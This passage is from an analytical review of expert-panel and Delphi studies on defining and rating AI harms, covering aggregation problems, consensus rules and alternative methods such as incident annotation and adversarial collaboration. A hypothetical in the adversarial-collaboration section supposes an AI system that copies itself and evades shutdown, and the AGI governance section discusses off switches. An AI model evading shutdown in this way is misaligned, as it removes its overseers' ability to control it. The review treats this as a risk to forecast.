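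Mean severity fell for every risk in this scenario, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Unsurprisingly, panellists expected precautions to help. The fall is poor evidence of how much precautions would help, because the same people rated both scenarios and one was defined as an effort to reduce risk. One panellist noticed that estimates for overreliance had shifted by about five percentage points, and wondered how much of the shift came from a habit of choosing round numbers. Saeri and colleagues kept the scenario description short to avoid anchoring people on a particular figure, and they accept that panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

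### An average is not an agreement

The consensus rule did not cover severity. Saeri and colleagues explain that a rule for single ratings doesn't suit answers in which each panellist spreads 100 points over five levels. That is fair, but they could still have reported the median and interquartile range of the probabilities panellists gave to catastrophe.

An average can hide disagreement among experts. Suppose eight of ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other two put it at 95%. The mean is 20.6%, which is about ten times the median and which none of them believes. If all ten had said 20%, the published average would be nearly the same, but a government would have much better reason to treat it as the shared view of the field and act on it.

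The press has already confused the experts' average probability estimate with the share of experts who hold a view. International Business Times claimed in the full headline of *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The study found that experts on average gave such capabilities about a one in five chance of causing catastrophic harm. The share who think AI could develop them is probably much higher.

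Some very high answers may have come from panellists who thought harm from AI had already passed the catastrophic threshold. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI exceed it every year, and there was a similar comment about AI-enabled scams. Anyone who believes this should put nearly all their points on "catastrophic", because they think it has already happened. If a tenth of a panel did so and everyone else gave 5%, the average would be about 14.5%.

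The lowest averages also look suspiciously high. Even under Pragmatic Mitigations, all 24 risks averaged above 5%, including toxic content and AI welfare. For toxic content, the catastrophic level means something like civil war or a worldwide breakdown of trust. One panellist called catastrophe from toxic content alone unlikely within five years but kept "a small tail risk". On a 100-point form, people will often write 5 or 10 to express a small chance, when on reflection they might mean one in a thousand. A few very high answers would also raise the average, and we can't tell from the published means which explanation is right.

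Panellists also answered a simpler question that avoids most of these problems. All 272 saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The top three received about twice that share, but nearly three-quarters of the panel did not choose even the most popular one. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity, perhaps because people worry about harms that the severity scale does not capture well.

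### Why 18 risks at 10% don't make one big number

In the study's press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers say that nobody should combine the 18 probabilities into a single chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2030, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

A simplified case shows how much depends on the overlap. Suppose each of the 18 risks has exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

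1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85%

If every catastrophe would count under all 18 risk headings at once, the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 10%. If the risks instead fall into three independent groups, and those within a group always coincide, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

The last two cases are more realistic than the first, since the same deaths can count under several of the study's risks. Even if the risks are correlated, the combined figure can't be lower than the largest single one, so anyone who accepts the panel's 22% for dangerous capabilities has to put the overall chance at 22% or more. The data don't support a more precise estimate, since Saeri and colleagues never asked for a joint probability.

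In the press release, Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, calls it "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10% probability across so many areas. The number of areas is less worrying than he implies, because it depends on how the researchers categorized the risks. If they had split weapons and cyberattacks into five categories, the count of risks above 10% might have risen to 22 with no change in the actual danger.

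### Are the probabilities too high?

Nobody has tested how well calibrated this panel is, and Saeri and colleagues name this as a limitation. They chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. But they note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Their definition of an expert also makes a worried panel more likely, because it covers people who work on identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI, and a researcher who had concluded that such harms are exaggerated would be less likely to spend two years on them.

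To defend the panel's estimates, Saeri and colleagues say that they agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is weak evidence, because an estimate within a factor of ten of 20% could be as low as 2%, and a government would respond to those two figures quite differently. The comparison is also difficult because the definitions differ. The Metaculus question they cite covers 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Earlier tournaments, which produced forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, used much stricter definitions, such as the deaths of 800 million people.

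IDM compares the results with the roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century estimated in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. The two numbers are compatible, because a $100 billion loss within five years is far more likely than human extinction within a century. We can therefore tell almost nothing from the difference about which group was better calibrated.

Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks, and they cite American guidelines for dam safety. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* makes the stronger claim that this is true of "most established" frameworks. An engineer can inspect a dam and compare it with thousands of others, some of which have failed, but the panel had no record of AI catastrophes to work from. If the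 panel's figure referred only to catastrophes that kill a million people, the argument would hold even if the figure were ten times too high, because a 1% chance of that many deaths is still far beyond what a dam's owner could accept. But the panellists did not give a separate probability for a million deaths. Their figure also covers purely financial catastrophes, and a society might tolerate a 1% chance of one of those.

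### Criticism and events since the survey

The study has attracted little published criticism so far. The team's forum post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, has no comments on the discussion site LessWrong, and most press coverage repeats the headline results. The most detailed objections come from Saeri and colleagues' own list of limitations and from the panellists' comments, both of which the team, to its credit, published.

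The MIT AI Risk Initiative writes on its website that "experts point to three implications": stronger controls, rules with enforcement, and international coordination. The study does not show that the 272 experts agreed on these recommendations. Some panellists called for regulation in their comments, but Saeri and colleagues state in the paper that they did not ask which measures would work or should be adopted. The recommendations are the researchers' own argument, which may well be a good one. It draws on the ratings and on economic theory about companies that gain from taking risks while others bear the consequences.

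The last round closed in November 2025, so the ratings also don't reflect anything that happened in AI in 2026. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* discusses the study alongside reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed, and the subsequent US executive order on early government access to advanced models. The panellists might rate cyberattacks higher today. Their ratings for the Pragmatic Mitigations scenario could have moved in either direction, depending on what they thought of the order.

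Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the survey to track how expert judgment changes as AI improves. To interpret those changes, they would first need to publish how much the ratings moved between September and November 2025, when the experts had little new to react to except the panel's own answers.

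## What have other Delphi studies of AI harms found?

Other Delphi studies of AI have asked experts to rank ethical issues, rate policies and safeguards, or estimate damage. None of the studies described here asked its panel to define harm. Their results range from no clear consensus to agreement on 87% of items, but much of that variation comes from differences in what the facilitators asked and how they counted the answers.

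### Three rounds without a consensus

In *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) asked experts which ethical and human rights issues of AI are most pressing and which remedies should come first. They identified 1,200 experts and invited 231. Forty-one gave usable responses in the first round, 26 in the second and 43 in the third. The rounds ran from October 2019 to October 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

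The researchers counted anything as an ethical or human rights issue if the literature or a panellist described it as one. This suits brainstorming because it excludes nobody's concern. But it also meant that panellists never had to argue about what belongs on the list, which is the main dispute to settle when defining harm.

In the first round, panellists named the three issues they considered most important. The most common were lack of transparency (19 mentions), lack of privacy (17), and bias and discrimination (17). Harm to physical integrity was mentioned only once, although death and injury come first in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk.

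In the second round, panellists rated each issue from 1 to 5 for reach (how many people it affects), significance, and attention (how likely it is to stir public debate). Misuse of data ranked highest for reach, bias and discrimination for significance, and the disappearance of jobs for attention. The questionnaire described significance as the impact on individuals, but the published results describe it as importance to society. An issue such as damage to democracy could score quite differently under these two definitions.

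Stahl and colleagues found that most issues scored lower for attention than for significance, and took this to mean that the issues get less attention than they deserve. The exceptions were job losses and the "awakening" of AI. The comparison is shaky because the two scores measure different things, so equal scores don't necessarily mean that an issue gets the right amount of attention.

Panellists also rated 52 possible remedies for desirability, feasibility and probability. The researchers averaged the three scores and took the 15 highest-scoring remedies into the last round. To their surprise, these included no legislation, and many legal options ranked in the bottom 15.

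The averaging may explain part of this. Suppose panellists give a new law 5 for desirability, 3 for feasibility and 2 for probability, and give a code of conduct 3, 4 and 5. The law averages 3.3 and the code averages 4, so the code goes through although the panel finds the law much more desirable. Stahl and colleagues found that remedies already in use, such as codes of conduct and expert groups, scored higher for probability than for desirability. Turoff kept desirability and feasibility separate in the Policy Delphi so that facilitators could see such differences.

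In the last round, each panellist could choose three of the 15 remaining remedies. Methods for systematically testing AI systems came first with 16 votes, followed by frameworks and guidelines for managing projects with 13. Only 37% of the panel chose testing methods, and those who did disagreed on who should do the work, with suggestions including "global experts", "Europe" and "industries".

Stahl and colleagues expected general agreement in at least some areas, and they offer two explanations for not finding it. One is that "AI" covers too many technologies to be a useful starting point, so they recommend repeating the study on something narrower, such as machine learning, or AI in transport or medicine. The other is that the issues and remedies depend on each other. For example, protecting personal data can affect who faces discrimination and who profits from a system, so panellists can't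 easily rank one concern above another.

Both explanations are plausible, but the study's design made consensus hard to detect. Each round asked a new question, so panellists never re-rated an item on the same scale after seeing the group's answers. The ethics committee also required anonymous data, so the researchers couldn't track individuals between rounds. We therefore can't tell whether feedback brought these experts closer together.

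### What a European panel wanted and what it expected

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi, which aims to bring out disagreement, to study how the European Union governs AI. They invited 203 experts in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. Most respondents were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-profit groups. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

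Experts on the European panel each chose up to three risks to democratic societies that they found most prominent, but the panel did not define harm. Concentration of power in AI companies came first (55%), ahead of disinformation (45%) and discrimination (41%). The 272 experts in the largest study also had power centralisation and disinformation among their top three concerns. This overlap mildly supports both findings, though the European question was only about democracy and didn't offer weapons or cyberattacks as options.

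The clearest tension was between what panellists wanted and what they expected. Most (86%) considered robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and 86% considered this undesirable. Many also wanted more citizen participation, but the panel ranked it last against other priorities. Ojanen and colleagues suspect this was because panellists doubted it was feasible.

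Panellists agreed much more about enforcement. To keep the EU's AI Act (its main law on AI) from going out of date, 84% thought it important to give the authorities enough resources to enforce it, and 80% opposed relying on the industry to regulate itself. This seems to contradict the study by Stahl and colleagues, where laws were rated poorly. The two panels may have held different views, since Stahl's answered before the EU had proposed the Act and the European panel answered as it was about to take effect. But the European panel also rated desirability separately, so a law that panellists wanted didn't lose points for being unlikely.

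The written comments are more useful than the ratings for defining harm. Panellists gave similar ratings to the overall risk from AI over the next two decades, averaging just under 4 out of 5. Their comments showed that some were thinking of damage to society in the near and medium term, and others of long-term threats to humanity's existence. A facilitator with only the ratings would have reported agreement. One panellist also objected to the AI Act's approach of sorting systems by risk, because it leaves out values that are hard to express as risks. A severity scale could leave out the same values.

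The consensus rule used by Ojanen and colleagues also makes agreement look stronger than it was. They added up the shares of the two most popular neighbouring answers, one of which could be neutral, and called a total of 80% or more "high" consensus. When asked whether governments would severely restrict large AI models for safety reasons within a few years, 41% of panellists answered "unlikely" and 41% were neutral. This counts as high consensus, although half of that group had not taken a side. The researchers say they found more consensus, "or at least neutrality", than they had expected, and the rule probably contributed.

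The researchers call the Policy Delphi "uniquely suited" to AI governance because it focuses on disagreement, but they ran no conventional Delphi study for comparison. The panellists' comments support a more modest claim, that asking for reasons reveals differences that ratings hide. In the second round, the researchers let seven new people join, asked different questions, and shared only general findings from the first. Panellists therefore had little opportunity to answer each other's arguments, which is much of the point of a Policy Delphi, so the exercise was closer to two linked surveys.

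### Agreeing on safeguards without defining the harm

A panel on health care reached far more agreement. *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* (Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2026) covers AI that uses patients' own accounts of their health, usually from questionnaires, and measurements from devices such as phones and smartwatches. The researchers drew up recommendations from the literature, and the panel rated them online in two rounds between January and March 2025. Twenty-three experts answered the first round and 27 the second, 21 of them from Portugal.

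Consensus required 80% of panellists to agree or strongly agree. Of the 63 recommendations in the final round, 55 passed, and eight of those had unanimous support. All 27 panellists agreed, for example, that hospitals and developers should train staff in cybersecurity, and that AI systems should flag possible errors in their output.

Few people would oppose these safeguards, such as training staff. The wording of some items made disagreement even less likely. For example, supporters of strict rules and of light ones could both accept regulation that protects patients "without stifling innovation", an item that received 93%.

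The eight recommendations that failed tell us more.

| Recommendation | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Publish the databases and statistical methods behind an AI system | 78% |
| Assess benefits separately for patients, providers and administrators | 78% |
| Let patients revise the information they have given | 74% |
| Periodically ask patients to reaffirm their consent | 74% |
| Tell people how developers used their data | 74% |
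| Let patients contest AI decisions they disagree with | 70% |
| Use AI to help patients analyse their own data | 70% |
| Regularly publish reports on how the system performs | 67% |

Most of the items that failed to reach consensus would give patients or the public more power or information. 89% of panellists supported a patient's right to an explanation of what an AI system recommends, but 70% supported letting patients contest it. Only two of the 27 panellists represented patients, so the result can't show whether patients themselves would regard being unable to contest a decision as a harm. Two of the failed items were each one panellist short of the 22 needed for consensus.

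The panelists unanimously supported regular assessments of AI's effects, including "patient harm", but nobody asked them what counts as patient harm. One doctor might include anxiety from a false smartwatch alarm, while another might count only physical injury. Both could support the recommendation but complete the assessment differently.

The researchers showed every first-round item again so that panellists could reconsider. But recommendations that panellists suggested in the first round were rated only once. The survey used a public link without a login, so the researchers could not check that the same people came back or that each person answered once.

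The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, studied how to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its report, *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), defines AGI as AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems at least about as well as people. The project first put 22 questions to 55 experts and used their answers to write 41 possible requirements for governing AGI. It then ran a real-time Delphi from mid-November to the end of December 2023.

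The best-supported design for a United Nations agency on AGI included a way for both people and an automatic system to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules. Seventy per cent of respondents rated this 9 or 10, though one participant warned that an off switch could cause damage if someone triggered it by mistake or an attacker used it. Only 29% gave a 9 or 10 to building in software that lets governments audit an AGI continuously. The Millennium Project still included this in its summary of recommendations, without reporting there how few participants had rated it so highly.

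The panel also rated five models of global governance, and none had a clear lead. The most popular, an international body of governments, companies and others working with narrower AI systems, got a high or very high rating for effectiveness from 51% of the panel, compared with 41% for the least popular.

Reported figures for the size of the panel also differ. The 2024 report says that 338 people signed in and 113 of them gave no answers, which leaves 225, but elsewhere it gives the number who answered as 229. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) describes the exercise as a survey of 335 people, although about a third of them apparently only read the questions.

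### Mental health, children and clinical errors

Few Delphi studies seem to define narrower harms, such as those chatbots do to mental health, those AI does to children, or those from clinical errors. These harms seem well suited to Delphi, because a facilitator can recruit people who deal with them at work. Ojanen and colleagues note that most Delphi studies of AI look at its uses in a particular sector, such as health care, education or manufacturing.

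Some Delphi studies have examined AI's benefits rather than its harms. For *The benefits and future potential of generative artificial intelligence*, researchers recruited 15 mental health experts, all of whom took part in the first round, and asked them what good AI could do. An expert who thinks chatbots are dangerous has little to contribute to such a study, so its results can't be compared with a list of harms to learn whether experts think the benefits outweigh them.

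*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* would give a facilitator who wanted to define these harms plenty of material for a first questionnaire. It lists 22 types of risk and harm from 32 conceptual articles and sorts them into five groups. The list would need work before a panel could rate it. Emotional dependence appears as both a psychological and a behavioural harm, so an expert might rate it twice. The list also puts suicidality next to hallucinations (false statements that a chatbot presents as fact), which are hazards rather than harms because they may mislead somebody or have no effect.

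Clinicians have agreed fairly well on one narrow task, though not in a Delphi study. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians independently used a shared rubric, or set of written criteria, to rate how safely chatbots handled simulated conversations involving suicide risk. Their reliability was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers commonly ask for at least 0.70. According to the paper, clinicians in other recent studies had been substantially inconsistent. The rubric may well have helped, but measuring how much would require a comparison with clinicians who rated the same conversations without it.

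Even so, the clinicians were applying existing criteria. They agreed on which responses were unsafe according to the rubric, but they could have done so without agreeing that the rubric covers the right dangers.

### Nine experts on one kind of cyberattack

The most relevant study of a narrow harm is about cyber misuse. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks for the non-profit SaferAI and used a modified Delphi study for one of them. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their main disagreements with a facilitator, and estimated again.

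The researchers had already defined harm as economic damage. This made the estimates comparable, but an attack on a hospital that killed patients would count only for what it cost. Each model multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The experts estimated how these would change if AI systems could solve increasingly hard tasks from two standard tests of hacking ability. This question is much more definite than "How serious is AI-enabled hacking?" because it specifies which capability to imagine.

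The experts still disagreed widely. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied far more than their estimates of the chance of success. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a probability can't exceed 1, while the damage from an attack has no obvious upper limit. Disagreement also grew as the test tasks became harder, so the experts disagreed most about the more capable systems, which a safety rule would most need to cover.

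Modest differences on each factor can add up to an enormous difference in the total, as two invented experts show.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 300 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $3 million |
| Expected yearly damage | $50 million | $1.8 billion |

The two experts never differ by more than a factor of three on any one estimate, yet Expert B's total is 36 times as high as the other's. Under the thresholds in California's law, Expert B's total would be a catastrophe, and the other expert's would be a serious harm below them. The breakdown shows where the experts differ, so they know what to discuss. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing their numbers, but they advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

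The forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* claims that experts reach consensus much more easily on such narrow questions, but it gives no measurements of its own. It also expresses doubt about whether this gain remains after the answers go through the rest of a risk model. The invented experts show why that doubt is reasonable.

Experts can also agree on the damage but disagree about what to do about it. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a small group of experts' estimates about programs that spread themselves between computers. The median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. GovAI concluded that AI companies should test for the capability, but the experts disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would best reduce the risk.

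### Proposals for AI companies

In 2023, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries that companies trying to build AGI could adopt. They included Delphi among the techniques for analysing risks. The SaferAI study fits that idea fairly closely, except that an outside group ran it.

According to Murray and colleagues, companies still typically tie their safeguards to what a model can do, as OpenAI does. A model's capabilities don't show how much harm would follow or how much of it the safeguards would prevent, and a panel could help to estimate both.

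The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mentions expert panels as one of several ways for a company to gather information about a risk, alongside others such as literature reviews and incident databases. A company could follow the Code without running a Delphi study, and if it did consult a panel, it would not have to keep the experts anonymous or hold a second round.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that the Delphi method takes months of coordination and specialists' time, which makes it impractical for most uses. This is likely one reason companies haven't made it routine.

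### Do experts agree more easily about narrow harms?

Stahl and colleagues attributed their panel's lack of consensus to the breadth of "AI" and therefore recommended narrower studies. The health care study appears to support their explanation, but the other cases make the pattern much less clear.

| Study | Last-round panel | Task | Did the panel define harm? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and colleagues | 43 | Ranked issues and remedies | No | No clear consensus |
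| Ojanen and colleagues | 19 | Picked top risks, rated policies | No | High on some policies, none on others |
| Seringa and colleagues | 27 | Rated safeguards | No | 55 of 63 items passed |
| Millennium Project | About 225 in total | Rated requirements and governance models | No | 70% gave the off switch 9 or 10 |
| Murray and colleagues | 9 | Estimated probabilities and quantities | No, researchers chose economic damage | Wide spread on quantities |
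| Saeri and colleagues | 214 | Estimated the probability of five harm levels, chose top concerns | No, researchers supplied a scale | Strong on some ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, untested for severity |

The health care and cyber panels both had narrow subjects, but only the health care panel agreed on much. Its experts said whether they approved of a safeguard, while the cyber experts had to give numerical estimates for events that haven't happened, and narrowing the subject doesn't provide the evidence they lacked.

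The method of counting matters at least as much. If the health care panellists had been allowed to choose only three of their 63 recommendations, their votes would have scattered and they would have looked as divided as the panel in the 2023 ethics study. The reverse also holds. In the second round of that study, average scores went as high as 4.7 out of 5. If a share *s* of the panel had answered 3 or lower, the average could have been at most:

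5(1 − s) + 3s = 5 − 2s

If more than 15% of those panellists had answered 3 or lower, the mean rating could not have reached 4.7, even if everyone else had answered 5. At least 85% must therefore have answered 4 or 5, which would have passed the health care study's 80% rule. So the panel agreed strongly on at least one rating, although it is known for its lack of consensus.

The panelists also differed. Most of the health care experts came from one country and shared a field, which could lead them to agree on almost any topic. The clinicians who rated chatbots shared a profession and used the same rubric.

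This evidence is too thin to show whether experts agree more easily on narrow harms than on AI harm in general. A facilitator could test this within one study by randomly dividing a panel in two. One half would rate the severity of "harm to mental health from AI", and the other would rate a specific case, such as a suicidal teenager who attempts suicide after a chatbot gives them advice on methods. Both halves would use the same scale, consensus rule and number of rounds. The facilitator would need to repeat the comparison with several harms, since one badly chosen case could decide the result.

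## What could supplement or replace the expert panel?

Knowing how AI systems work does not give anyone special authority to decide which losses matter most. A security engineer can estimate how many hospitals an attack would shut down, but she has no better claim than a patient to decide whether a week without treatment is worse than a leak of a town's medical records. Better questionnaires can't resolve this objection to an expert panel, because the objection is about who answers them.

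Experts do know how harms arise, though, and people can't weigh a loss properly without knowing what it involves. Someone might rate a leak of genetic data no worse than a leaked password, for example, if they hadn't considered that only the password can be changed. Some victims don't even know they were harmed, such as an applicant whom a biased hiring system rejects without explanation. The objection to relying on experts is therefore strongest when a definition says what counts as harm or how severe it is, and weaker when the task is to sort harms into categories, where knowing their causes helps.

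### Separate panels for experts and affected people

As a compromise, a facilitator can give the same statements to a panel of experts and a panel of people who have suffered the harm or could suffer it. Suppose 9 of 15 experts and 14 of 15 job applicants agree that a biased rejection harms an applicant who never finds out about it. If the facilitator pools the votes, agreement is 77%, which meets a 75% threshold for consensus. Reporting the panels separately, at 60% and 93%, lets a regulator see that the experts fell short of that threshold.

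Research on rheumatoid arthritis shows that specialists can miss outcomes that matter to patients, even when they see patients every week. Specialists had agreed on a core set of outcomes that every drug trial should measure, including pain and swollen joints. When patients joined the specialists' conference on outcomes in 2002, they said that fatigue, which was not in the core set, was among the things that mattered most to them. In 2006 the conference endorsed measuring it. The patients took part in workshops and did not form a separate Delphi panel, so this case can't show how far their ratings would differ from the specialists'.

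Choosing the affected people is difficult. A panel of applicants whom hiring software rejected would leave out the people it helped to find work. The facilitator also has to decide in advance what happens if the panels disagree. When the question is what counts as harm, the facilitator could include anything that either panel accepts. Disagreements about severity are harder to resolve. If patients rate a leak at level four and engineers rate it at level two, level three might satisfy neither group.

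### Testing a definition on recorded incidents

Asking two people to apply a definition to the same case can show whether it is as clear as it looks. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) used this test in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, working with AIAAIC, a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues involving AI and other automated systems. They also criticized the public's usual exclusion from identifying and classifying harms.

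More than 25 volunteers, including journalists, lawyers and computer scientists, answered an open call in June 2023. They surveyed about 50 users of the repository, reviewed existing lists of harms and human rights charters, and asked outside experts to comment on a draft. To test the draft, each annotator read about an incident, chose the harms it involved from menus that showed the definitions, and marked each harm as actual or potential. The group compared the answers to find incidents that people had classified differently, and revised the wording. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, the volunteers made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. The resulting taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms.

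To measure agreement, the group's software calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, and 0.6 when they disagree in 20% of comparisons and chance alone would make them disagree in 50%. Abercrombie and colleagues expect the average to rise as the taxonomy improves.

A rising alpha would be weaker evidence of clearer definitions than it seems, because the people who revised the definitions also applied them. After two months they may have learned what their colleagues meant by "reputational harm", even if the written definition was no clearer. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the working group has tested the taxonomy. Giving new incidents to new annotators would be a much better test and would take fairly little work.

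Thirty-nine incidents are also few for 69 categories. If each incident involved three specific harms, there would be 117 examples, or fewer than two per category on average, and most of them would be of common harms. The repository relies on published reports, so harms that nobody noticed never enter the test.

Applying definitions to cases can still reveal problems that a panel might miss. The taxonomy defines harm as damage to "third-parties" resulting from the use of a system. The paper gives teenagers' addiction to social media as an example of a social problem, but the teenagers are users, and a strict reader might not count users as third parties. A panel could unanimously approve that wording without noticing the problem, but annotators would run into it as soon as they classified such a case.

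Annotation mainly helps with sorting harms, though it can also expose unclear wording about what counts as harm. It can't determine what ought to count, since annotators could apply a bad definition consistently. The AIAAIC taxonomy also has no severity levels, but annotators could test a severity scale in the same way. Before the panel votes on a draft definition, a facilitator could have annotators apply it to recorded incidents, then show the panel the cases on which the annotators disagreed.

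### The OECD's definitions of incident and hazard

Governments can also write the definition themselves. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, did this for "AI incident" and "AI hazard". According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the definitions took more than 18 months of deliberation among experts and policymakers.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes how the OECD developed its definitions. OECD staff surveyed more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws, and wrote drafts. An expert group with co-chairs from the European Commission, two US government bodies and a Slovenian research institute discussed the drafts. A working party of government officials also discussed them, with input from business, trade unions and civil society. A committee of member governments approved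 the result in March 2024.

Under the OECD's definition, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
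- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident, so near misses are hazards. A break-in that damages nothing would probably be an incident if it violated someone's legal right to privacy, and a hazard if it didn't.

Notes beneath the definition settle many harder cases. Psychological harm belongs under health, while a company's financial losses and damaged reputation belong under property. Harm to democratic processes may belong under infrastructure in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and under communities elsewhere. That flexibility probably made it easier for governments to agree, but it also means two countries could record the same attack on an election under different headings.

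The definitions diverge on severity. A "serious" incident includes any death, along with "serious harm" to health or property, and each jurisdiction may decide what "serious" means. The OECD defines an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources. An attack that injured forty people might therefore be a disaster in a small town with one clinic but not in a large city. California's threshold of more than fifty people is the same in both places. Both approaches are defensible, but the OECD's depends on whether a place needs outside help, while California's depends on how many people were hurt.

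Leaving severity open matters in the next stage of the work. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible criteria for describing an incident and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. One of the seven is severity, for which the person reporting has to choose hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster or "other". The number of deaths and the size of the losses are optional. If France and Japan each report 40 serious incidents, readers can't tell whether the two countries suffered similar harm or used different thresholds for "serious". Perset and colleagues accept that reports will vary and think that studying the differences will show how perceptions of incidents vary. The differences would be easier to learn from if reporting the number of people harmed were mandatory too.

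Researchers also still use the terms differently, despite the definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for events that caused or could have caused harm, including what the OECD calls hazards.

An official working group answers the authority objection better than a Delphi study does, because governments have a recognised role in deciding what the law should protect. But it brings back the committee faults that Dalkey wanted to avoid. Delegates know who is speaking and for which country, and they are under pressure to find wording that everyone can accept. Perset and Aranda list dozens of contributors but don't record what they disagreed about, so an outsider can't tell whether a phrase had general support or was a compromise that few people liked. A working group can settle, for official purposes, what counts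 as harm and how to sort it. The OECD's group did much less on severity, the question most in need of an answer.

### Adversarial collaboration

A committee may hide a disagreement behind vague wording. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree, and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Researchers call a question a crux if its answer would change the opponents' minds.

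After its 2022 tournament revealed large disagreements about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Half were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and half were sceptical. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They spent many hours reading and discussing each other's arguments. According to the institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data and code, participants also made conditional forecasts for each crux, estimating the chance of catastrophe if a given event happened and if it didn't.

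To see what makes a good crux, suppose two people are considering whether an AI system will copy itself and evade shutdown in a test by 2030.

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, as estimated now | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that a system passes the test | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if one does | 24% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if none does | 4% | 0% |

They are now 19 percentage points apart. The gap would shrink to 14 points if a system passes the test and to 4 if none does. Either result would bring them closer because the outcome matters to them and they disagree about how likely a pass is. If they agreed on that likelihood, the expected gap would stay at 19 points, however much each of them learned from the result.

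In the study, neither group moved substantially towards the other. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The participants expected one of the best cruxes they found for the years to 2030 to close only about one percentage point of that gap. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the study as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration, which seems fair.

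The groups were much closer on a broader question, which was whether AI would have severe negative effects over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The concerned group's estimate was only a third higher than the sceptics' on this question, but about 170 times as high on the narrow one. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon a catastrophe might come and what form it might take, which is not clear from the term "AI risk". There were only 22 participants, and the institute selected them because they disagreed, so these figures are weak evidence of how common each view is.

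Adversarial collaboration could help a panel on AI harm separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. Suppose two panellists disagree about whether losing a job to AI counts as harm. The facilitator asks both to imagine that everyone who loses a job finds another at the same pay within a month. If they then agree that there is no harm, they were disagreeing about the labour market, and an economist can help. If one still objects because the work gave people's lives meaning, the dispute is at least partly about values, and employment statistics won't settle it. The method is therefore most useful for deciding what counts as harm and for comparing levels of severity. It takes a lot of time, so a facilitator would probably reserve it for the few items on which a panel remains divided.

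### Google's hybrid of experts and a language model

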